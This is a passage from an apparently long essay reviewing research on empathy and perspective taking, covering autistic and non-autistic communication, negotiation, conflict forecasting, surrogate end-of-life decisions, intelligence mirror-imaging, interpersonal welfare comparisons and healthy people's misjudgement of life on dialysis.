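The same group ran a much larger version, and a journal approved the methods and predictions before they collected the data. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, tested 311 adults in six-person chains in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. Each chain passed on one fictional and one factual passage, and the analysis allowed for differences between chains. Only some participants knew whether the others in their chain were autistic.

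This time the mixed chains did as well as the others. The data were about 8 times as likely under a model that ignored chain type as under one that included it for the fictional passage, and 125 times as likely for the factual passage. The autistic chains again did not differ significantly from the non-autistic chains overall, although they lost details of the fictional passage slightly faster, which the researchers had not predicted.

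The prediction about rapport also largely failed. People in non-autistic chains felt the most rapport. When telling the story, they rated it over 30 points higher, out of 500, than people in mixed or autistic chains. If people got on best with others of the same neurotype, people in autistic chains should also have reported more rapport than people in mixed ones, but they didn't. Rapport was somewhat higher when people knew their partners' diagnoses.

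Crompton and colleagues suggest that the new participants were more varied in age, IQ and background, so other differences between partners may have hidden the effect of autism. The autistic participants were also younger than those in 2020, and younger autistic people may try harder to appear non-autistic. These explanations are possible, but it's at least as likely that the difference between chains in the 2020 study had little to do with autism. The larger study is the better guide to how well people pass on a story.

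How accurately people pass on a story is a poor guide to whether they understand each other's feelings, because a listener can repeat a story accurately without any idea of what the teller felt. The failure to replicate therefore doesn't weaken the findings on expressions and mental states. Milton's claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people has reasonable support, but there is much less support for the claim that the two groups communicate badly in general. In both experiments autistic adults passed on information about as well as non-autistic adults, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they lack social ability whoever they are with. However, the 2025 participants all spoke and their average IQ was high, so the result may not hold for autistic people with intellectual disabilities.

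### Long acquaintance and the wish to understand

Most of these experiments involve strangers, so they measure little of what friends and spouses learn about each other over the years. In one experiment by Eyal and colleagues, participants predicted the opinions of both their romantic partner and a stranger. In the control group, guesses about partners correlated 0.33 with the true answers, and guesses about strangers 0.07. The couples had been together for eleven years on average, which helped, but perhaps less than most couples would expect. Some of the benefit may have come from participants projecting their own opinions, since partners tend to agree. A list of opinions also misses much of what partners know about each other, such as whether a silence means anger or tiredness, or when a joke is forced.

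Participants also have little reason to try. Nothing happens to them if they misjudge a face, whereas a mother who misreads her son's silence may face the consequences for weeks. Kristi Klein and Hodges found in 2001 that paying people for accurate inferences improved the scores of both men and women, and removed an advantage that women had sometimes shown. The prize in the Coke and Pepsi study had a similar effect. Low laboratory scores may therefore partly reflect low effort, although the perspective takers in Eyal and colleagues' experiments tried harder without becoming more accurate.

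Caring about someone could improve accuracy in ways that these tests don't measure. It helps keep one's attention on the other person, as Steinberg noted, and that person may also notice the caring. The new mothers in Hodges's study felt better understood by women who had been through the same thing, although those women read them no more accurately than the others did. People may say more to someone who seems to understand them. If Peter thinks Joan understands him, he may tell her about the rent and his father, and she may then know more about what he feels than anyone else in the office.

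## Predicting what other people will decide

Suppose Joan has talked to Peter and knows that he is frightened. The firm offers him three months' pay if he gives up his right to contest the dismissal, and she wants to predict whether he will sign. Knowing that he is frightened isn't enough, since a frightened man might take the money at once or fight for his job. She also needs to know what options he thinks he has, what he expects from each, and what constrains him, such as a deadline or a promise to his wife.

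A small mistake about any of these can reverse the prediction. Suppose Peter would get nine months' pay if he won his case and nothing if he lost, and that he picks the option with the higher expected payment. If he thinks he has a 40% chance of winning, contesting is worth 3.6 months' pay to him and he will refuse the offer. If he thinks his chance is 30%, it is worth 2.7 months' pay and he will sign. Joan could therefore predict the wrong decision after misjudging his estimate by only ten percentage points. The same mistake would matter less if she were judging his mood, because being slightly more hopeful would make him only slightly less frightened.

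Constraints on what people can do are easy to miss because they are not in those people's minds. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley retells a story from an American officer whose unit in Afghanistan gave civilians a telephone number for reporting Taliban fighters. The officer estimated that the unit spent about $2 million on billboards and banners, but few people called. The Americans imagined that the civilians didn't know the number or didn't want to inform on anyone. When they finally asked, they learned that many people had tried to call, but the Taliban shut down the phone towers before coming into town. An officer could have fully shared the villagers' fear without guessing that the towers were down.

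### Bargaining with an opponent

Negotiators have a strong reason to work out what the other side will accept. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) studied MBA students taking negotiation courses, comparing those who thought about an opponent's interests with those who attended to the opponent's feelings.

In two of the three studies, pairs of students bargained over a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller needed money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. They could both benefit from a lower price plus a future job for the seller, if they discovered that option.

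In the first study, 24 of 35 pairs found such a deal. Pairs who scored higher on a perspective-taking questionnaire were more likely to succeed, though the result was barely statistically significant. Only the buyer's score made a difference, probably because the buyer has to draw out the seller's plans and see their value. Scores for empathic concern did not reliably predict success. The study is weak evidence by itself, because the students rated themselves a week after negotiating and self-ratings are a poor measure of skill.

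The second study is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned buyers to different instructions. Pairs reached a deal 76% of the time when the buyer tried to understand the seller's thoughts and interests, 54% when the buyer tried to understand the seller's feelings, and 39% in a control group where buyers concentrated on their own role. The difference between the interests group and the control group is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between the interests and feelings groups could be. Sellers were happiest with their treatment when the buyer had focused on their feelings, rating it 6.3 out of 7, compared with 5.7 when the buyer had focused on their interests and 5.0 in the control group.

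The third study measured how much each side gained. In 73 pairs, a recruiter and a job candidate bargained over eight issues, and each had a private list of the points each outcome was worth. The candidate could earn up to 4,000 points on the bonus and 1,600 on vacation time, and the recruiter's values were reversed. If points rise evenly along each scale, splitting both issues down the middle gives each person 2,800. Each earns 4,000 if the candidate gets the full bonus and the recruiter gets her way on vacation, but to find that trade they have to discover that their priorities differ. Only the recruiters received special instructions.

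| What the recruiter did | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total | Pairs reaching the maximum of 13,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered her own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| Imagined the candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| Imagined the candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

Recruiters who imagined the candidate's thoughts did better than the control group, and so did their opponents. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings earned 1,128 fewer points than those who imagined his thoughts and 423 fewer than the control group, though the second gap is small enough to be chance. Their opponents did very well. Attending to feelings therefore seems to have reduced the recruiters' own share without making the pair as a whole worse off. Galinsky and colleagues suggest that the goodwill it creates may help in later dealings, or in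 disputes where people arrive angry and want to be heard.

Empathy meant empathic concern in the first study and imagining feelings, a form of perspective taking, in the others. None of the studies shows what happens to a negotiator who actually shares an opponent's emotion.

These gains do not necessarily conflict with the 25 experiments in which imagining another person's perspective did not make judgments more accurate. Galinsky and colleagues measured deals, not accuracy, and their students negotiated face to face for up to 50 minutes. A buyer who wondered why the seller was selling could ask him and learn about the boat. Perspective taking may have helped mainly by prompting better questions.

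Considering other people's perspectives can also do harm when their interests look threatening. Epley describes a simulated negotiation over cod stocks, in which four people represented fishing groups and talked for 25 minutes about a fair solution. Each then reported how much their group would catch. Participants who first considered what each of the others would think was fair became more distrustful and took more fish than those who had not. Epley argues that people in such disputes already overestimate their rivals' greed, so thinking carefully about the rivals brings that mistaken belief to mind. It gave the fishing groups a reason to take their share before the others did, whereas the buyer in the petrol station negotiation found a shared interest by looking into the seller's position.

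### Forecasting real conflicts

Generals, managers and diplomats often have to predict the decisions of people they can't question. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, tested how well people do this with no particular method. They described eight real conflicts that were obscure or disguised so that few people would recognise them. The conflicts included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover, artists demanding public money and nations preparing for war. Participants predicted each outcome by choosing from three to six options, and random guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

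Students were right 29% of the time and experts 32%. People surveyed beforehand had expected the experts to reach 45%. Experts with less than five years' experience in managing conflicts did slightly better than those with more. Accuracy varied widely between cases. Most people correctly forecast the outcome of the nurses' dispute, but only 5% of the students and 10% of the experts were right about the artists' dispute, where guessing would have been right 17% of the time. Both groups apparently had the same wrong idea of how that dispute would go.

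Forecasters are often advised to stand in the other person's shoes. Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this advice in *Role thinking*. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 organisational behaviour students to think about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, and then to forecast the decision. This barely improved their forecasts. But when other students played the parties and argued with one another, their group decisions matched the actual ones 60% of the time.

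Green, in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, reports a similar gap across eight conflicts and includes forecasts by 23 game theorists, who study the mathematics of strategic choice. The studies used overlapping but not identical sets of conflicts, so small differences between the rows below mean little.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
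| Unaided judgment, students | 29–32% |
| Unaided judgment, experts | 32% |
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Thinking about the parties' roles, students | 33% |
| Thinking about the parties' roles, naval postgraduates | 31% |
| Students acting out the roles together | 60–62% |

The role players were no wiser than the others, and they too used their own minds as models. The likely difference is that each had only one party to imagine. Green and Armstrong argue that conflicts are too complicated to think through, because the parties act, react and change as they deal with each other. A lone forecaster has to invent the union's demand, the management's answer and the union's response, whereas a role player has to respond to a real demand from someone who wants it met. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises that players be somewhat similar to the people they represent, and every kind of simulation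 depends on that similarity.

If a forecaster can ask the people whose behaviour is in question, there is little reason to imagine what they will do. When the Obama administration was considering whether to let gay soldiers serve openly, 1,167 retired officers warned that the change would eventually break the volunteer force. The Pentagon meanwhile surveyed 115,052 soldiers, and 70% of them expected no effect or a good one. A study one year after the change found almost no effect. Epley points out that the officers had all been soldiers themselves. Some of them, though, may have been expressing opposition more than making a forecast.

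### Choosing for a patient

Doctors often need a decision about a patient who can no longer make one. In most American states they turn to a relative or someone the patient has named, who is legally expected to make the choice the patient would have made. Researchers can test how well relatives predict that choice by asking patients and their relatives separately about the same imaginary illnesses.

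*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate than those who hadn't.

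Tossing a coin would give about 50%, since most of these questions have two possible answers, but a fairer comparison is with someone who knows what most people want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tests a crude rule built from opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Those scenarios were easier than average, and the rule and the surrogates may have erred about different patients. Still, relatives who had often known the patient for decades did no better than a rule that used no information about the individual.

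Recent Swiss data show the same pattern. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) asked 667 people aged 50 or over what their partners would want near the end of life, and compared their answers with the partners' own. On three questions about medical treatment, they got an average of 1.9 right. In the sample, 95% would forgo life-prolonging measures if they lost capacity with little hope of regaining it, 63% wanted resuscitation in their current health, and 59% would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. Someone who always gave the majority answer would therefore get about 2.2 right on average. Part of the gap arises because participants could answer "don't know". More than 80% felt that they knew their partners' wishes rather well or very well. They were more accurate than the other participants, but still overconfident.

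When relatives wrongly predict what a patient wants, their errors lean towards their own wishes. *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions* (Marks and Arkes, 2008) examined wrong predictions by the surrogates of seriously ill patients. Of the 144 surrogates who were wrong about resuscitation, 62.5% had predicted what they themselves wanted for the patient. The same was true of 88.4% of the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain. If surrogates' own wishes were evenly split between the two options, about half of the wrong predictions would match those wishes by chance, so the lean is modest for resuscitation and strong for the choice between extending life and relieving pain.

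Marks and Arkes call this projection, but the match has more than one possible cause. A wife who can't bear to lose her husband may let her wish to keep him alive influence her view of what he wants, which is different from assuming that he is like her. Or she may wrongly believe that he wants every treatment, and want it for him for that reason. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) found further evidence for projection. Surrogates' own treatment preferences explained more of the variation in their decisions than the patients' actual preferences did.

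A relative can also predict a patient's wishes correctly and still choose something else. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (2019) cites evidence that people expect others to take about the same risks as they would, yet choose more cautiously for others than for themselves. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, asked American adults what a husband or wife should choose for an unconscious 85-year-old. When the patient had been unsure, people tended to recommend what they would want for themselves. But some overrode wishes that the patient had put in writing, and knowing the patient better would not have changed those answers. Respondents were more likely to disregard a request for life-extending treatment when the patient had dementia, and they chose unwanted treatment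 for some patients without dementia.

The evidence on talking beforehand is less discouraging than the 2006 review suggests. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) collected studies of surrogates' accuracy in situations involving dementia and found a median of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.9 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail about end-of-life care. Other studies found no benefit. These mixed results are roughly what one would expect from the couples who interviewed each other about half of a questionnaire and did no better on the other half. A husband who once remarked that he didn't want to be a burden has told his wife very little about feeding tubes. In a 2009 study of only 14 pairs, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced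 dementia were correct, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The difference could easily be luck, but a video does give people something to react to that they couldn't get from imagination alone.

All these studies treat the patient's answer as correct. But the patient is usually well enough to answer and is only imagining the illness, so a cold-hot gap may distort what he says. A relative who disagrees with him could occasionally predict better what he would want when ill, without anyone being able to tell.

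### Mirror-imaging and strategic empathy

Intelligence analysts call projection *mirror-imaging*, meaning that someone fills a gap in their knowledge of a foreign government by assuming it will act as their own government would in its place. Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, warned against it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), but admitted that analysts sometimes resort to it because they don't know how the other side is thinking.

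His example was India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which surprised American intelligence agencies. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who led an inquiry into the failure, concluded that officials had expected India's new governing party, the BJP, to behave as Americans would. Testing would bring economic sanctions, which an American would have seen as a reason to wait. But the party had said in its election platform that it would reconsider nuclear policy and exercise the option of acquiring nuclear weapons. Jeremiah found other faults, including too few people to study satellite pictures, so mirror-imaging was only part of the explanation.

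strategy+business, a management magazine, gives Stalin as an earlier example. On its account, Stalin saw that Hitler wanted power, as he did himself, and was sure that Hitler would not endanger it by invading the Soviet Union while Germany was still fighting Britain. The invasion came in June 1941. Stalin had asked what he would do in Hitler's place and kept his own priorities and his own sense of risk, which is a failure of what simulation theorists call quarantine. The reading is plausible, but it is a diagnosis after the event of a man who also had to weigh German deception and distrusted British warnings.

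Some writers reply that such failures come from knowing too little about the adversary, and that trying to see things from his point of view is still the right aim. The psychologist Ralph White argued during the Cold War for "realistic empathy", meaning understanding an enemy's thoughts and feelings without sympathising with him or excusing him. The historian Zachary Shore, in *A Sense of the Enemy* (2014), calls the skill strategic empathy. He advises watching most closely how a leader behaves when events break the usual pattern, because the sacrifices he makes then reveal what he most wants. On this view, the analysts of 1998 needed to imagine being Indian politicians who had a promise to keep, rather than Americans protecting an economy.

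Galinsky and colleagues open their paper with a favourite example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Tommy Thompson, an adviser to President Kennedy who had known the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev well, suggested promising not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Khrushchev could then say that he had saved Cuba. Thompson gave this advice before anyone knew the outcome, so it is better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards. But Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and it's impossible to say how much of the result was due to Thompson's insight.

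Green and Armstrong's experts gained almost nothing from their knowledge of conflicts, but they were experts in types of dispute, and the disguised descriptions would have kept them from using any knowledge of the particular people. The experiments therefore didn't test strategic empathy by someone in Thompson's position. A harder problem for strategic empathy is that an adversary has reasons to mislead. Joan can ask Peter whether he will sign, and a wife can ask her husband about resuscitation, but Indian officials were hiding their preparations for the tests. An analyst may have to rely on what a government has told its own voters and what it has accepted losses to pursue in the past. Writers on strategic empathy are probably right about what analysts lacked in 1998, but they have not shown that analysts can reliably get it.

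### Agents without human motives

LessWrong's entry on "empathic inference", its term for predicting others by using one's own brain as a reference, notes that the method takes much less effort than modelling a brain as a physical system. It relies on the other agent having motives like ours. People share many motives, and even Hitler and Stalin had hunger, fear and a dislike of humiliation in common. As examples of misuse, the entry cites people who took hurricanes for expressions of God's anger, and people who put themselves in the place of a superintelligent AI and conclude that it must be benevolent or malignant.

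In the model of Joan and Peter, this is the case where the correlation between the two is zero, and any weight on one's own reaction makes the prediction worse. Perspective taking usually works by adjusting for differences, which can't fix the problem here because there may be no shared starting point. Someone who imagines being such an agent will still arrive at an answer, and it may feel as natural as her answer for a colleague.

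## Judging how well or badly another person's life is going

Joan may know what Peter feels and predict what he will do, and still not know how bad losing his job is for him, or whether it is worse for him than for somebody else. She needs to know this if she has to decide whom to help. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a man who can't use his ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most. John Harsanyi was an economist and a utilitarian, meaning he thought we should make total welfare as large as possible. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe a man who gives $5 to a malaria charity because he believes that a child with a mosquito net will gain far more than he loses.

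The decisions about the ticket and the net require comparing differences in welfare, meaning how much each person gains or loses. Other decisions require comparing levels, meaning who is worse off to start with. A utilitarian needs only differences, because a gain adds the same amount to the total wherever the person started. Someone who wants to help the worst-off person first, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed in one version of his theory of justice, needs levels to identify that person. The person who gains most may not be the worst off, since a rich music lover may gain more from the ticket than a poor friend who dislikes Mozart.

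### Why choices are not enough

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that science could not support comparisons of welfare between people, because nobody can observe two people's feelings and compare them. Economists had come to rely on choices, which anyone can observe, and they can learn a good deal about one person from them. Suppose Peter prefers a place on a retraining course to nothing, and is indifferent between £500 for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the course and otherwise nothing. If people choose gambles by their expected welfare, £500 would raise his welfare 60% as much as the course would.

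An economist could record this by scoring receiving nothing as 0, the money as 6 and the course as 10. She could also use 0, 60 and 100, or 50, 56 and 60, since all three sets predict the same choices. Now suppose that Maria, another dismissed colleague, has exactly Peter's preferences but feels every gain and loss ten times as intensely. Their choices would not show this difference. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) argues that even the strongest of several kinds of evidence is compatible with more than one way of comparing people's utilities, though he thinks there are non-arbitrary ways of choosing among them.

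Few people can accept that comparisons of well-being between people are meaningless. The economist Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned might have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. It obviously did not, and nobody needs to study Nero's choices to know that.

### Imagining each life in turn

Harsanyi's answer, first published in 1953, was that people make these comparisons through "imaginative empathy". He meant a demanding kind of perspective taking, in which one imagines having the other person's character, as Adam Smith's consoler does with the bereaved father. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) sets out the method. A spectator imagines having a person's income, health, upbringing and tastes in a particular outcome. She does the same for another person, then asks herself which life she would rather have. Economists call her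 ranking of such lives her extended preferences.

Suppose Joan has one free place on a retraining course to give away, and Peter and Maria both want it. Peter has a pension and loves learning. Maria has two children and no savings, and she hates classrooms, though the qualification would get her slightly better pay. Joan imagines living each person's life with the place and without it. She would most like Peter's life with the place and least like Maria's without it, so she scores these 100 and 0. She scores the other two by comparing them with gambles between the best and worst of these lives. Living as Peter without the place seems to her as good as a 60% chance of the best life, so it scores 60. Living as Maria with the place seems as good as a 25% chance, so it scores 25.

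| Who gets the place | Peter's score | Maria's score | Total | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Maria | 60 | 25 | 85 | 25 |

Peter gains 40 points from the place and Maria gains 25, so a utilitarian would give it to Peter. Someone who puts the worst-off person first would give it to Maria. These scores depend on Joan imagining each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she had pictured Maria's flat and children but kept her own love of study, she might have scored Maria's life with the place at 50. Maria's gain would then have been larger than Peter's, and a utilitarian Joan would have given her the place even though Maria hates the classroom.

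Harsanyi needed two more assumptions to turn Joan's scores into facts about welfare. One was that every spectator would rank the lives as she does. He argued that people's tastes have causes, such as genes, education and experience, and that the same psychological laws connect causes and tastes in everyone. Two spectators who knew the laws and took all the causes into account should therefore agree. Greaves and Lederman reject this, using an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values understanding above money, and Neil does the opposite. Both could learn everything about how an academic comes to love academic life and a banker to love banking. Olga would still prefer to be the contented academic and Neil the contented banker, because the causes that shaped their tastes also shaped their preferences between whole lives.

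The other assumption was that scores based on gambles measure welfare and not the spectator's attitude to risk. If Joan enjoys risk, she will accept a gamble at worse odds than welfare alone would justify, and so score the middling lives too low. Suppose the true figures are 77 for Peter without the place and 50 for Maria with it, instead of 60 and 25. Peter would then gain 23 from the place and Maria 50, so a utilitarian should give it to Maria.

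Harsanyi accepted that spectators would often make mistakes, especially about people from a very different culture. He imagined a group who say they greatly enjoy an esoteric kind of abstract art that does not move him, and thought he might have no way to tell whether they enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But he pointed out that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful, and that few moral or political decisions depend on cases this hard.

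### If welfare is getting what one prefers

Many economists hold that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of his preferences, meaning that the world is as he wants it to be, whatever he feels about it. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that we should give up this view because it can't support the comparisons between people's welfare that morality requires.

If the view is right, Peter's utility is just his position in his own ranking of outcomes, and Maria's is her position in hers. We can't compare these positions by counting the outcomes above and below them, because the count depends on how finely we divide outcomes and how many the person has thought of. Once we include gambles, infinitely many outcomes lie above and below any middling one. Choices between gambles do give us distances within a ranking, but if the ranking has no top or bottom, the distance in each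 direction is infinite for both people.

That leaves rankings with a best and a worst outcome. Hausman argued that the only right way to compare these is to score each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. If Peter and Maria are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so on this view neither can be worse off than the other. Other writers had defended this "zero-one rule" as a way of treating people fairly. Hausman derived it from the idea of preference satisfaction alone, then used its consequences to argue against judging well-being by preference satisfaction. Someone who can imagine greater bliss has a higher top to his ranking, so an ordinary comfortable life falls further below it, and he counts as worse off than a less imaginative neighbour with the same life.

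*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla, 2009) gives a simpler counterexample. Two men each have what they would choose above everything else, but one is depressed and the other is happy. The zero-one rule implies that they are equally well off. An economist might answer that a man's best choice could not leave him depressed, but that is a claim about how choices relate to feelings, and relying on choices was meant to avoid claims about feelings.

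Harsanyi's method seems to let us compare Peter's well-being with Maria's, because a spectator's extended preferences put both lives in one ranking. Hausman asked whose ranking should count. Peter's well-being can't depend on what a bystander happens to prefer. And if the bystander would rather be Peter because she thinks he is better off than Maria, she has already made the comparison that her preference was supposed to provide.

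Hausman's argument is strong against the view he attacks, but it does not show that comparing people's welfare is impossible. If welfare depends even partly on how life feels, one of Sevilla's two men is worse off than the other, and the remaining difficulty is finding out by how much.

### Adler's revision

Adler's own objections concern what the spectator has to imagine. In his example, Sue Dean, born in 1980, has to decide whether she would rather have had Cleopatra's life or Shakespeare's. She would have to imagine being born in the first century BC or writing *Hamlet*. If the time of her birth is part of what makes her the person she is, neither is possible. She could leave out the impossible parts, but they may be what made the life good or bad. She could treat the exercise as make-believe, but people want different things from fiction than from their own lives, and may prefer a tragic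 life to an uneventful one because it makes a better story.

A spectator may also prefer a life for reasons unrelated to welfare. Suppose two men commit the same crime, and one goes to prison while the other goes unpunished. A spectator who believes strongly in punishment might prefer to be the man in prison, even though that man's life is worse.

Adler proposes to replace empathy with sympathy, meaning care for someone, or empathic concern. To compare two outcomes for Cleopatra, death by snakebite and life in a Roman prison, Sue asks which she would want if she cared only about Cleopatra, instead of imagining being her. Sue can do this for someone born two thousand years before her, and caring about Cleopatra rules out wanting to see her punished. The idea comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who holds that a person's good is what someone who cared for her would want for her. The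 method works for two outcomes in one life, but nobody can care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time. To compare two people, Adler's spectator therefore judges directly which of them is better off.

Greaves and Lederman think Adler's first objection fails because people can want things they know cannot happen. A sick woman can wish she were well even when she knows she will not recover. Similarly, John can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus without believing that he could turn out to be either. Greaves and Lederman also think Adler's remedy gives up too much. If the comparison between two people is a judgment about who is better off, preferences no longer explain what makes it true, which was the purpose of the method.

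Greaves and Lederman have a different objection to Harsanyi's programme. Suppose Olga and Neil would each rather live in the town than in the country. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga in the country than Neil in the town, and would rather be Neil in the country than Olga in the town. If we respect all these preferences, Olga in the town is better off than Olga in the country, who is better off than Neil in the town, who is better off than Neil in the country, who is better off than Olga in the town. Olga in the town is then better off than herself. This can't happen if every spectator accepts each person's ranking of his own possible lives. Harsanyi had already required spectators to do so in 1977, for a different reason. He thought that a person's own preferences, not other people's ideas of what is good for him, define his interests. Greaves and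 Lederman argue that anyone who wants to ground comparisons in extended preferences must override people's preferences about their own lives, leave very many comparisons undecided, or accept an unattractive account of how preferences determine welfare.

Harsanyi's method has serious problems as a theory of what makes one person better off than another, but it may still describe how people find out who is better off. Adler's revision improves it for that purpose. If Joan asks what she would want for Maria's sake, she is less likely to let her taste in careers or her views on justice affect the comparison. But she still needs some way to compare Maria with Peter.

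### Whether simulation is reliable enough

In *Simulation and interpersonal utility* (1995), Alvin Goldman claimed that ordinary people compare welfare by simulation and that simulation is reliable for this purpose. On this account, Joan imagines having Peter's circumstances and wishes and notes how strongly she reacts, then does the same for Maria. Robbins's difficulty was that Peter's and Maria's feelings are in different minds, but Joan's two reactions are both in her own mind, so she can compare them as easily as two of her own headaches. Goldman also held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, so if simulation is reliable, Joan's comparison is justified without her having to prove that simulation is reliable.

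The philosopher Mauro Rossi examined the claim of reliability in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014) and concluded that a scientifically acceptable solution may be possible under certain conditions. His earlier doctoral thesis, *Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (2009), explains his caution. In it he argued that comparing utility between people is justified only if they are alike in the relevant respect, and that this assumption can't be defended either as the best explanation of the evidence or by appeal to what is innate. He thought a more modest defence might succeed. As *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) summarises it, we could not interpret other people's behaviour unless we believed that they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. That may entitle us to the belief, but it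 is not evidence that the belief is true.

Goldman's case depends on four premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The first is that people compare welfare by simulating. They often do, judging by the students who put themselves in the place of the hungry hikers, but they also use general knowledge. For example, anyone can work out that $5 matters less to a rich man than to a poor one without imagining being either.

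The second premise is that people simulate the right circumstances, and the third is that others would have the same kind of reaction to those circumstances. Joan can test both by counting how often her predictions come true. Both are more likely to hold when she imagines someone's burn than when she imagines someone's career.

The fourth premise, that reactions have the same strength in different people, is needed only for comparing welfare, and successful prediction does not support it. If all Peter's feelings were half as strong as Joan's, he would still make the same choices and use the same words, and her predictions would be just as accurate. So Goldman cannot use simulation's record in predicting behaviour to show that it is reliable for comparing welfare. Sevilla hopes that researchers will eventually be able to tell from brain states how strong a feeling is. But to learn which brain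 state goes with which strength, they would have to start from people's reports, so they would need the fourth premise too.

There is still a reasonable case for the premise. People have the same kind of nervous system, and someone who claims that burns hurt Peter half as much as they hurt everyone else ought to say what is different about him. Many practical comparisons would also be correct despite a large error in the premise. If Joan judges Maria's loss to be ten times as great as Peter's, her ranking is wrong only if Peter feels things more than ten times as strongly as Maria. When two friends might enjoy the Mozart concert about equally, an error of a fifth could reverse the ranking, but giving the ticket to the wrong friend would then make little difference.

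### How patients and healthy people rate the same illness

Researchers can test the second premise, that people imagine the right circumstances, by asking healthy people to rate life with an illness and comparing their ratings with patients' own. In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance did this for dialysis, in which a machine does the work of failed kidneys. On a scale from 0 to 1, patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, and healthy people thought it would be 0.39. Other researchers have found similar gaps for other serious conditions.

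The gap alone does not show who is wrong, since the patients may have claimed to be happier than they were. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested this by recording people's moods as they occurred. They recruited 49 patients who spent about three hours on dialysis three times a week and kept to a strict diet, and matched each with a healthy person of the same sex and race and a similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a small computer that beeped at random times, usually once in every 90 minutes of the day. At each beep, they rated their mood just before it, from very unpleasant (−2) to very pleasant (+2). The patients answered an average of 39 times each and the healthy people 43 times. At the end of the week, everyone estimated how much time they would spend in each mood in various circumstances.

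| Average mood, from −2 to +2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| As they remembered that week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Their estimate for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The patients' recorded mood was only 0.13 lower than the healthy people's, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 0.23. Yet the healthy people expected that on dialysis they would be unhappy on average, and their estimate was 1.08 below what the patients recorded, more than a full step on the scale. Most of them had been told to imagine having already been on dialysis for at least a year, so they were not just picturing the frightening first weeks.

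Riis and colleagues think the main reason is that healthy people fail to foresee adaptation, the way moods recover as people get used to a condition. The patients seem to have made the same mistake. They thought their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, but healthy people averaged 0.83. The patients didn't realise how much they had adapted, perhaps because they imagined the joy of getting well instead of ordinary life in good health.

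Another explanation, which psychologists call the focusing illusion, is that people who imagine dialysis think only about what they would lose. They picture the needle and the diet, and forget that they would still watch the same television programmes and see the same friends. Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies that count against this explanation, but their own experiment can't distinguish it from the failure to foresee adaptation, since either could produce the −0.38 and the 1.16.

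The patients also don't seem to have exaggerated their happiness to please their carers or to avoid seeming to complain. If they had, they should have remembered a better week than the one they recorded, but their average memory of it was exactly right. The healthy people remembered their week as 0.23 worse than it had been, which may account for a little of their pessimism about dialysis.

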